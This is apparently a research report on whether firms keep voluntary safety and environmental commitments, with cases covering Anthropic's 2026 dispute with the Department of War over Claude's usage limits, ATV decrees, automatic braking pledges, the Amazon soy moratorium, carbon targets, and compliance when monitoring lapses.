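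In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

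Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on February 26 and gave a different reason for each limit. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If OpenAI's contract forbids only what the law already forbids, it would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

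Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. By that reasoning, Anthropic could lift its limit on these weapons once the technology improved, but better technology would strengthen its case against surveillance.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

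### The government's case

Hegseth objected to giving "unelected tech executives" a veto over military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so it is hard to see why a supplier should be able to forbid a form of surveillance that Congress and the courts allow.

The Department also worried about how the limits would work during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible, but a commander could reasonably fear having to wait for a company's answer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

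These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company had never challenged the Department's right to choose its contractors. But to justify the designation, the Department needed to show that using Claude was dangerous.

Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found no support for this. Anthropic couldn't see, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it, and the limits existed only as written terms. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but argued that it could no longer trust the company. Yet on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

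### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Court | What Anthropic challenged | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors, and a designation under a defence procurement law | Ruling for Anthropic on almost all claims, August 27, 2026 |
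| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | 2–1 ruling for the government, September 25, 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The appeals court in Washington was more deferential to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and in September it upheld the designation.

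*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) is a critical account of the majority's reasoning by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. The 2018 law is aimed at suppliers who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority held that the law covers such conduct regardless of motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that this reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable.

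If the ruling stands, other companies will have to consider this penalty before they promise to limit military use. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

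### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract alone was a small loss. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of the $20 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reported to have earlier in 2026. A company might give up that much just to protect its reputation.

The penalty could have been much larger. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

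Anthropic had an interest in making the harm sound severe, because it was asking for emergency relief. In April, the appeals court described the risk as "relatively contained". Lin had blocked the broadest measures on March 26, within a month of their announcement, so Anthropic probably avoided much of the loss it had feared. But the designation the appeals court upheld is still in force. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

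The government penalized Anthropic for keeping a promise, whereas the battery firm in the earlier example faced a penalty for breaking one. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, which is good evidence of commitment, though it may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat or expected to win in court. Amodei had already called it contradictory to label Anthropic a security risk while threatening to treat Claude as essential to national security.

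The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. In their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court judges identified Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation. Lin concluded that the government had not shown it would have done the same without Anthropic's public criticism. If she is right, most of the harm to Anthropic came from that criticism, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract.

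Anthropic refused to remove the limits, but it was still exchanging draft contract terms with Michael in early March. A deal might have weakened the limits, and we don't know how far Anthropic would have compromised on the wording.

### Why Anthropic's limits lasted longer

Anthropic's limits were the narrowest of the three. OpenAI's old policy seemed to rule out even defensive cybersecurity, which gave the company an easy reason to rewrite it. Anthropic could sell the military almost everything the military wanted, and Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, its two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The limits became expensive because the Department would not accept any restriction on lawful use, even one that rarely applied.

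Employees may also have influenced whether these commitments lasted. Google made its pledge after a staff revolt but removed it seven years later. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it might have lost staff who had joined for that purpose if it had given in. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

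Having other customers doesn't explain well which companies kept their limits on military use. Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon because it sold mostly to other customers, but Google had a far larger business outside defence and still dropped its pledge.

Publicity may matter more. OpenAI changed its policy without an announcement, and Google changed its own in a post that also covered its annual progress report. Anthropic had to answer a public ultimatum by a deadline, so any retreat would have been widely seen. In a January essay, Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, which would have made backing down a month later more embarrassing.

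We can't tell from these three cases which of these differences mattered, because the companies differed in several ways at once and made their decisions in different years. Anthropic's own record is also mixed, since it removed its general promise to pause in the same week that it refused Hegseth's demand. OpenAI may eventually provide a closer comparison if the Department asks it for something that its red lines forbid. OpenAI would then face the same customer over similar limits, knowing what happened to Anthropic.

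## Industry pledges on vehicles, soy and emissions

Older industries offer more varied cases than the AI developers, and enough time has passed to see how their pledges turned out. Makers of all-terrain vehicles continued safety measures after a court order expired, carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes, and grain traders in Brazil promised not to buy soy grown on newly cleared rainforest. The soy pledge concerns forests rather than safety, but it is useful here because the date it became expensive is unusually clear.

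### All-terrain vehicles after the court order

All-terrain vehicles (ATVs) are small, open off-road vehicles with three or four wheels. In 1987 the US government sued the five main distributors on behalf of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) under a law against "imminently hazardous" products, according to the U.S. District Court's *Final Consent Decree* (1988). The companies settled in April 1988 by agreeing to court-enforceable consent decrees lasting ten years. According to CPSC (2005), they agreed to stop distributing three-wheeled models, put warnings on the vehicles and in the manuals, and try in good faith to write a performance standard that the agency would accept. They also agreed to offer training across the country and to recommend that children under 16 stay off the larger models.

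The age limit was probably the hardest of these terms to keep, because it depended on local dealers, who lost a sale whenever they turned a family away. In 1990 Yamaha, Honda and Kawasaki agreed to send undercover inspectors to about a quarter of their dealers in each of the next two years. Dealers who sold adult-size vehicles for children could lose their franchise, according to CPSC's *Government Agrees With Yamaha Honda And Kawasaki On Aggressive Steps*.

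Four days before the decrees expired in April 1998, Suzuki (1998) wrote to the CPSC describing the safety programmes it would "voluntarily continue or introduce". The agency had negotiated similar plans with other companies, and together the plans kept most of the decrees' requirements. But the plans, unlike the decrees, did not expose a company to punishment by a court if it broke them.

The share of dealers who followed the age recommendations then fell from 85% in 1998 to 60% in 2002 and 2003, before rising to 70% in 2004, according to CPSC staff quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2005). The staff thought compliance might have fallen because the voluntary plans were less strict than the decrees. That is plausible, but the end of the decrees doesn't explain the partial recovery in 2004, and a single figure from 1998 can't show whether compliance had already begun to fall.

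Competition may also have made the age limit more expensive for the companies that kept it, even though their own factories and products were the same as before. The five companies in the 1988 settlement had dominated the market, but others had entered since, and only a few of the newcomers signed plans in 1998. A dealer who refused to sell a large ATV for a 12-year-old could now lose the customer to a shop that stocked a brand with no age policy.

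The effect on injuries is harder to determine. Deaths and injuries fell for a while after 1988, but by 2005 campaigners were complaining of record numbers. More people riding ATVs would raise the total even if each ride were as safe as before. The decrees may never have done much for children, the people they were most meant to protect. In 1998 Lynch and colleagues, in Pittsburgh, concluded that the decrees had had little effect on accidents among children, according to the summary *Manufacturer Consent Decrees had Little Effect on All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries in Children*. If so, the later decline in dealers' compliance is better evidence of how promises weaken than of how many children were hurt as a result.

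In 2008 Congress made the terms compulsory. Under *15 USC 2089*, nobody may import or distribute a new ATV in the United States unless it meets a mandatory standard and the company follows an action plan that the CPSC has approved. The standard came from the industry's own trade body. Kaye (2018), a CPSC commissioner, explained in *Statement on ATV Action Plans* that the plans had to be "substantially similar" to the voluntary ones of 1998. Companies that had kept their promises had reason to welcome the law, because it imposed the same restrictions on newcomers.

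### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a likely crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on virtually all new cars by the production year that began in September 2022. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which announced it as a "historic commitment" (IIHS (2016)).

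The carmakers kept their pledge. The institute counted a company as meeting it once the company fitted the brakes to more than 95% of the light vehicles it built in a year.

| Production year ending in August | Carmakers above 95% |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Some automakers were slow to fulfill their pledge to fit automatic emergency braking. In 2020, five of the 20 were still fitting it to less than half their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Chrysler, raised its share from 43% to more than 95% in a single year (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia fulfilled the pledge only in the last year allowed (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill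 autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

The companies that acted early may have done only what their customers wanted. By August 2018, before any deadline was near, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking to at least 93% of their vehicles, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The late companies are better evidence that the pledge mattered, because five of them finished in the year to August 2023, and a company that cared only about demand would have had no particular reason to finish then.

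Several things made this promise easy to keep. The carmakers had more than six years, so they could often add the brakes when they were already redesigning a model. Sensors usually get cheaper as companies buy more of them, and the institute noted that Stellantis's progress had brought the brakes to many more affordable cars. The cost of keeping the promise would therefore fall over time, whereas the battery firm's cost rose. Nearly every carmaker had signed, so none had to worry about a rival selling cheaper cars without the brakes. The institute and the regulator also published each company's progress every year, so the public could see which companies were behind.

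The industry was less willing to accept a stricter requirement. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that would require cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers could meet the pledge with systems that passed tests at no more than 25 miles per hour. Their main trade association argued that available technology could not meet the new rule, and in January 2025 it asked a federal court to overturn it.

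The lawsuit didn't break the pledge, which had never covered such speeds, and the association may have been right about the technology. But the perfect record of 2023 didn't show that carmakers would accept whatever braking standard safety required. They had kept an easier commitment, like the school orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example, which played well because they had chosen easier pieces.

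### Why the soy moratorium cost traders so little

In May 2006 the environmental group Greenpeace published a report that linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of millions of hectares of the Amazon rainforest. By July, two trade associations whose members handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. The associations renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008, to match a new forest law, which allowed members to buy soy from land cleared in those two years.

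Traders gave up very little under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, because farmers had plenty of land that was already cleared. According to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), people had cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares before the 2008 cut-off, and soy farmers could expand onto this land without breaking the rules. Soy production in the Amazon grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019 (Bren School, *Decade-long Amazon Soy Moratorium in Brazil reduced deforestation*). The researcher Holly Gibbs told Mongabay that 30% of soy expansion replaced forest before the moratorium, but only about 1% did afterwards (*Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation*, 2015).

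The moratorium was close to slack for the traders, in the sense used for the battery firm, which raises the question of whether it achieved anything. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tested this with satellite data on forest loss. Deforestation was already falling before 2006 because the government had begun enforcing its laws more strictly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the moratorium's effect.

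They dealt with this by making two further comparisons. They compared land in the Amazon that was suitable for soy with land that wasn't, and found that after 2006 the annual rate of deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on the suitable land. But something else, such as a change in soy prices, could have made soy land less attractive everywhere. So they made the same comparison in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna where the moratorium didn't apply, and found a smaller fall of 0.42 points. Using a full model that combines the two comparisons and adjusts for other differences, they attribute a fall of 0.66 points in the annual rate to the moratorium.

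Deforestation in the areas at risk from soy was about 35% lower than it would have been without the soy moratorium. Over ten years the moratorium saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, with a margin of error from 9,000 to 27,000. It accounted for only a quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy-suitable land between 2002 and 2016, so it helped government policy but could not have replaced it.

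A promise can be very easy to keep and still do a lot of good if it changes what other people do. Under the soy moratorium, a trader could easily buy from a different farm, but a landowner who cleared forest lost access to the buyers of 90% of the region's soy. This applied even to landowners who planned to graze cattle for a few years and then sell the land to a soy farmer. Much of the forest that the moratorium saved was not on soy farms.

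The traders could also find out who had broken the rules. Every year a working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies mapped the soy fields, compared them with the government's satellite records of deforestation, and gave traders a list of farms to avoid. In Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, Heilmayr and colleagues found that the rules had no significant effect where the group did not monitor and owners had not entered their farms in a public registry. The effect was largest where the group monitored and the farms were registered.

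In a study produced for opponents of the moratorium, an institute called IBCI argued that the policy had not reduced deforestation. Experts told Repórter Brasil that the study had methodological flaws (*Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*, 2026). A more serious worry is that the moratorium pushed some clearing into the Cerrado. Rausch and colleagues accept that there is evidence of this but still consider the moratorium the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy tried so far.

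### The tax law that ended the soy moratorium

The moratorium mainly cost people who wanted to clear land, many of whom had never agreed to it. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property, but the moratorium excluded soy from any newly cleared land, even if it was cleared legally. Farmers complained that traders were imposing a stricter law than the one Congress had passed.

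They found sympathetic politicians in Mato Grosso. In late 2024 the state passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part in the moratorium or similar agreements (ABC News, *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation*). A Supreme Court justice suspended this part of the law, then allowed it to take effect on January 1, 2026. He reasoned that a state need not give new tax benefits to companies whose requirements go beyond the law (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025).

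State auditors estimated that traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in benefits between 2019 and 2024, including about 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge (The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025)). That is about 250 million reais a year for each company. Keeping the promise had cost them very little for 19 years, but was about to cost each of them that amount every year.

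On January 5, 2026, four days after the law took effect, the governor of Mato Grosso announced that the trade association ABIOVE and major traders were leaving the soy moratorium, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*. Companies could have stayed and given up the tax benefits, but by July none were still listed on the moratorium's website (Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026)).

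This is the clearest case so far of companies dropping a promise because of its cost. Nobody learned anything that week to suggest that the forest needed less protection. The traders kept the promise while it was cheap, then dropped it within days when it became expensive, as the keep-or-drop condition predicts.

Brazil's competition authority also put pressure on the traders. In 2025 it temporarily suspended the agreement and exposed its members to possible fines, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). The authority was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. American drug makers ran into the same difficulty in 1993, when they asked permission to restrain their prices together. The moratorium worked because nearly every buyer applied the same rule, which also made it look like a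 conspiracy. Rausch and colleagues found no sign that farmers covered by the moratorium got lower prices than farmers nearby, which counts against price fixing. The competition case probably made leaving more attractive, but the traders stayed until the tax law took effect.

Leaving together may also have reduced the damage to the traders' reputations. A food company that objected to one trader's withdrawal could have bought its soy from another, but it had few other suppliers to choose from once traders handling 90% of the region's soy had all left. Companies that make a joint promise can count on their rivals to bear the same cost, but they also share the blame if they all break it.

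ABIOVE described the exit differently, saying that the agreement had "fulfilled its historic role". That would mean the moratorium had ended on its own terms, because the parties had agreed in 2016 to continue it until they judged that wider conditions for governing the forest were good enough. But Rausch and colleagues cite evidence that as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal deforestation, so those conditions had probably not been met. Most of the companies still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation, which replace part of what was lost. But without a common list of farms to avoid, a landowner turned away by one trader may be able to sell to another.

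On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the state tax laws and also ruled that the moratorium was constitutional (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Companies can therefore make such a promise, but states can make them pay for it. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. The soy producers' association in Mato Grosso said it would fight any attempt to revive the moratorium.

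If foreign governments made soy from newly cleared land hard to sell abroad, avoiding it would again cost traders little. In June the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law among the grounds for a 25% tariff on Brazil. The European Union has passed a law against importing goods linked to deforestation, though the law has since been weakened and delayed.

It is too early to measure the withdrawal's effect on the forest. Rausch and colleagues project that it will lead to another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. They got this figure by extending the earlier estimate of the moratorium's effect into the future. Some of the team work for Greenpeace and WWF, which had helped run the moratorium and defended it in court, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

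### Carbon targets and the problem of famous cases

We know about most of the promises discussed so far because something dramatic happened to them. Lawsuits and scandals produce court records and newspaper articles, but a company that quietly keeps its promise for ten years leaves very little to write about. Counting famous cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often promises last. It is better to list promises without regard to how they turned out, then look up what happened to each one.

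Jiang and colleagues did this for the carbon targets mentioned earlier. They used the largest database of companies' climate disclosures to select every firm whose 2020 target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a main category of the firm's emissions. On average, these firms had promised to cut emissions by 24%.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
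| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Most firms said they had kept their promise, a better record than the famous cases suggest. How much better depends on whether the 320 firms that did not report the outcome met their targets. One of these was Finnair, Finland's national airline, whose accounts did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived. By then it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service.

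Some of the silent firms had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and the silent firms as a group cut emissions about as much as the firms that succeeded. But they had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for the silent firms that had promised to cut total emissions, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 silent firms, about 200 failed without saying so, more than twice as many as the 88 firms known to have failed. The overall failure rate would then be about 28%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the silence, because only 15% of the silent firms stopped reporting in 2020.

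Newspapers covered 48 of the 633 successes (about 8%), 3 of the 88 failures (about 3%), and none of the targets that disappeared. Journalists mostly wrote about what companies had told them, and all 12 firms that issued a press release about their result had succeeded. Press coverage can therefore make commitments look less reliable than they are, because a sudden reversal by a well-known company attracts attention, or more reliable, because promises that fade away attract even less attention than promises that companies keep.

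These firms faced few consequences for missing their targets. Besides the lack of a market reaction, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or the firms' environmental ratings, except that one rating agency gave a lower score to firms that missed an easy target. Announcing a target, however, had improved both media coverage and ratings. A firm could therefore benefit from making a promise and lose little by breaking it, which was also the weakness of the battery firm's promise to its engineers.

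The press covered only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three firms had admitted in their own reports that they missed their targets, while only a third of the failed firms with available reports did so. In the days around the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6% and FedEx's about 4%, relative to what would normally be expected. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused the falls, since other news could have moved the shares. But if it did, investors punished firms that had been honest, which gave other firms a good reason to keep quiet about missed targets.

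The results by industry give some support to the idea that firms abandon promises when keeping them is expensive. Targets disappeared more often in industries with high emissions, where cuts are usually harder to make. In the energy industry, only two firms admitted failure, but 39% stopped reporting. Yet firms with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than the rest. Perhaps ambitious firms were also more capable, or perhaps the size of a target is a poor guide to what it costs a particular firm to meet it.

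Countries that require companies to disclose environmental information had more disappearances, which is surprising if we expect disclosure laws to keep companies honest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer silence to admitting failure, and that firms elsewhere may have reported successes that weren't real.

We can't use the 61% to estimate how often AI developers will keep their safety promises. The firms in the study reported their own results, and they were larger and had better environmental records than others in the database. Many may have chosen targets they expected to reach anyway. The study also doesn't measure how the cost of each promise changed, so we can't tell from it how many of the 633 would have kept a promise that suddenly became expensive, as the soy traders' did. It is useful as a correction because it shows that firms keep ordinary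 promises more often than the famous ones, and that they break more ordinary promises than anyone reports.

A much larger test will come in 2030, when many corporate climate targets fall due. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a climate target in 2025, and that many of those targets were at risk.

### The cases compared

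The outcomes below use the categories from the battery example where they fit. The reasons given are those the evidence best supports, and they are least certain for ATVs and carbon targets.

| Case | What first held companies to the promise | What changed | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATVs | Court-enforced decrees from 1988 | The decrees expired in 1998, and rivals without promises entered the market | Mostly continued on paper, but fewer dealers followed the age limits; compulsory from 2008 | Weaker enforcement and more competition |
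| Automatic braking | A public deadline and yearly progress reports | The equipment probably became cheaper | Kept by all 20 carmakers by August 2023 | Low cost, and nearly every rival had signed |
| Amazon soy | Pressure from Greenpeace and buyers, with plenty of cleared land to use instead | Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from participants in January 2026 | Dropped within days | Keeping the promise became expensive |
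| Carbon targets for 2020 | The firms' own published targets | The target date arrived | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% no longer reported | Many targets were probably within reach, and silence carried little penalty |

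## What firms do when inspection or penalties are relaxed

All-terrain vehicle dealers followed the age limits less often after the court orders expired, but the share that complied never fell below 60%. Perhaps turning away families with young children had become routine. If compliance can become a habit, a few years of strict enforcement might be enough to make a safety commitment last.

Some researchers have studied what people do when an inspector is away or a penalty lapses. Court cases and company announcements are poor evidence by comparison, because so much else changes at the same time. Most of the studies concern pollution, which instruments can measure whether or not a regulator is looking.

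### Air quality on the days nobody measured it

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires every county to keep fine particles in the air below set limits. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Daily measurement is expensive, so many monitoring sites operate only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes before the year begins.

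Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites, in 563 counties, that took readings one day in six. On average, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or around monitors for toxic chemicals that had no legal limit.

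Years of cleaner air on monitoring days, which came every sixth day, did not create a lasting habit around 490 monitoring sites that closed. While the sites operated, pollution was about 2.1% lower on monitoring days than on other days. The monitoring calendar continued after they closed, so Zou could compare the same dates. Pollution on the old monitoring days had risen to the level of the other days, while the gap remained at similar sites in the same states that stayed open.

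This kind of restraint was unlikely to become a habit, though, because a factory can put off some work for a day without buying equipment or retraining anyone. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product makers, which use only about 60% of their capacity and so have more choice about when to run.

The main weakness is that the satellite data couldn't show who had cut back, because the satellite measured all the air above a ten-kilometre square, once each morning. Local governments may have been partly responsible. On days when the monitors were running, they were about 10% more likely to begin a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. Some may also have switched monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with forecasts of bad air, and found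 suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

More frequent measurement seems to narrow the gap. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Weaker enforcement during the pandemic

On March 26, 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, testing and reporting if the agency agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. The policy ran until August 31, according to Brookings' *Don't ignore the links between poor air quality and public health*. A company that stopped testing was less likely to be caught if its emissions rose.

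*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared counties with at least six industrial sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases to counties with fewer. It used daily air measurements from late February to late April and adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, estimated from mobile phone data. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), estimates that pollution rose by 11.8% in the more industrial counties relative to the others. If the announcement caused this rise, some firms restrained their pollution less within weeks, even though their industries had been subject to these rules for decades.

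But the announcement came just as the pandemic was closing businesses and emptying roads. Pollution in industrial counties could have risen relative to other counties without any company breaking a rule, if factories there kept running while pollution fell elsewhere. Adjusting for travel only partly solves this problem. The data also cover whole counties, so they can't show which companies polluted more, if any did.

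Persico and Johnson also linked the extra pollution to more COVID-19 cases and deaths, but those estimates changed between versions of the study. One version put the increases at 39% for cases and 19% for deaths, and the published one put them at 53% and 10.6%. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the research, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The pollution estimate is more relevant here and changed less, but it is weaker evidence than Zou's because the one-day-in-six schedule Zou studied was unrelated to anything else that was happening.

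### Companies that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to find and report their own violations. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

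The link between a plant's past record and whether it kept its commitment is the best sign of habit in any of these studies. But a plant may have a good record because compliance is cheap there, in which case its next promise will probably be cheap to keep too. The study's main weakness is that plants chose whether to make the commitment and regulators chose which plants to watch, so neither was random. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

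The finding about threats is a problem for governments that threaten a law to get promises from companies. A company that volunteers only to avoid punishment gets what it wants when the regulator accepts its promise, and may then have little reason to keep it.

### A fine that made things worse

Removing a penalty does not always return people to how they behaved before it existed. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998; final version 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which forced a teacher to stay behind. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Some centres then fined parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time. Six centres introduced the fine and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the paper.

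After day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late arrivals rose and eventually almost doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers until the fine made extra care something they could buy, and that this sense of obligation did not return when the fine ended. Parents may also have learned from such a small fine that nothing worse would happen.

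The study covered only ten centres and tested one very small fine, so it can't show what a large fine would have done. Parents also know the teacher they are keeping waiting, whereas a company's managers may never meet the people a broken promise would harm. Still, a regulator that sets a low maximum fine could make the same mistake as the centres, because managers who had felt bound by a safety rule might start to treat the fine as the price of ignoring it.

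### What could make restraint last

The simplest reason for restraint to continue is that the firm has already bought the safety equipment. Suppose the battery firm can prevent fires with a machine that costs 1,000 to buy and 10 a month to run. Before buying it, the firm weighs the full cost against the benefit of keeping its promise. Once it owns the machine, switching it off saves only 10 a month, so a little goodwill is enough to keep it running. The case is even stronger for automatic emergency braking, because a carmaker would have to change its designs to remove it.

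None of these studies tests this directly. The experiment in Gujarat, India, described below, comes closest. About 41% of the plants there had scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of exhaust gases, yet many plants exceeded the limits. The averages don't show whether the plants with scrubbers were the ones that complied. A plant could also run its equipment only during the auditor's visit, because the plant and the auditor arranged the date in advance.

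A company may also employ people to defend a rule. They know why it exists, and a manager who wants to drop it has to argue with them. Chayes and Chayes made a similar argument about government officials and treaties. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies observed such staff, and a company can disband them, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. Specialists may also protect their employer's record more than the public. The officials who timed air-quality warnings around the monitoring, for example, were experts in air pollution.

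There is better evidence that customers influence compliance. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies in China certified to International Organization for Standardization management standards. How fully the companies complied depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked, and what penalties the companies expected from customers. This supports the idea that customers can take over from a regulator, but only if they keep checking.

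Courts could have a similar effect. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and it often considers what others in the industry do. A battery maker that removed a safety device its rivals still fitted would give an injured customer a strong argument. This argument would be weaker if the whole industry removed the device. None of the studies here measures this effect, so it remains conjecture, as does the influence of staff.

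### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Customers and regulators can respond to a broken promise only if they hear about it. Companies often hire outside auditors to check their conduct, but auditors who want to be hired again have an incentive to please the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove that incentive in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

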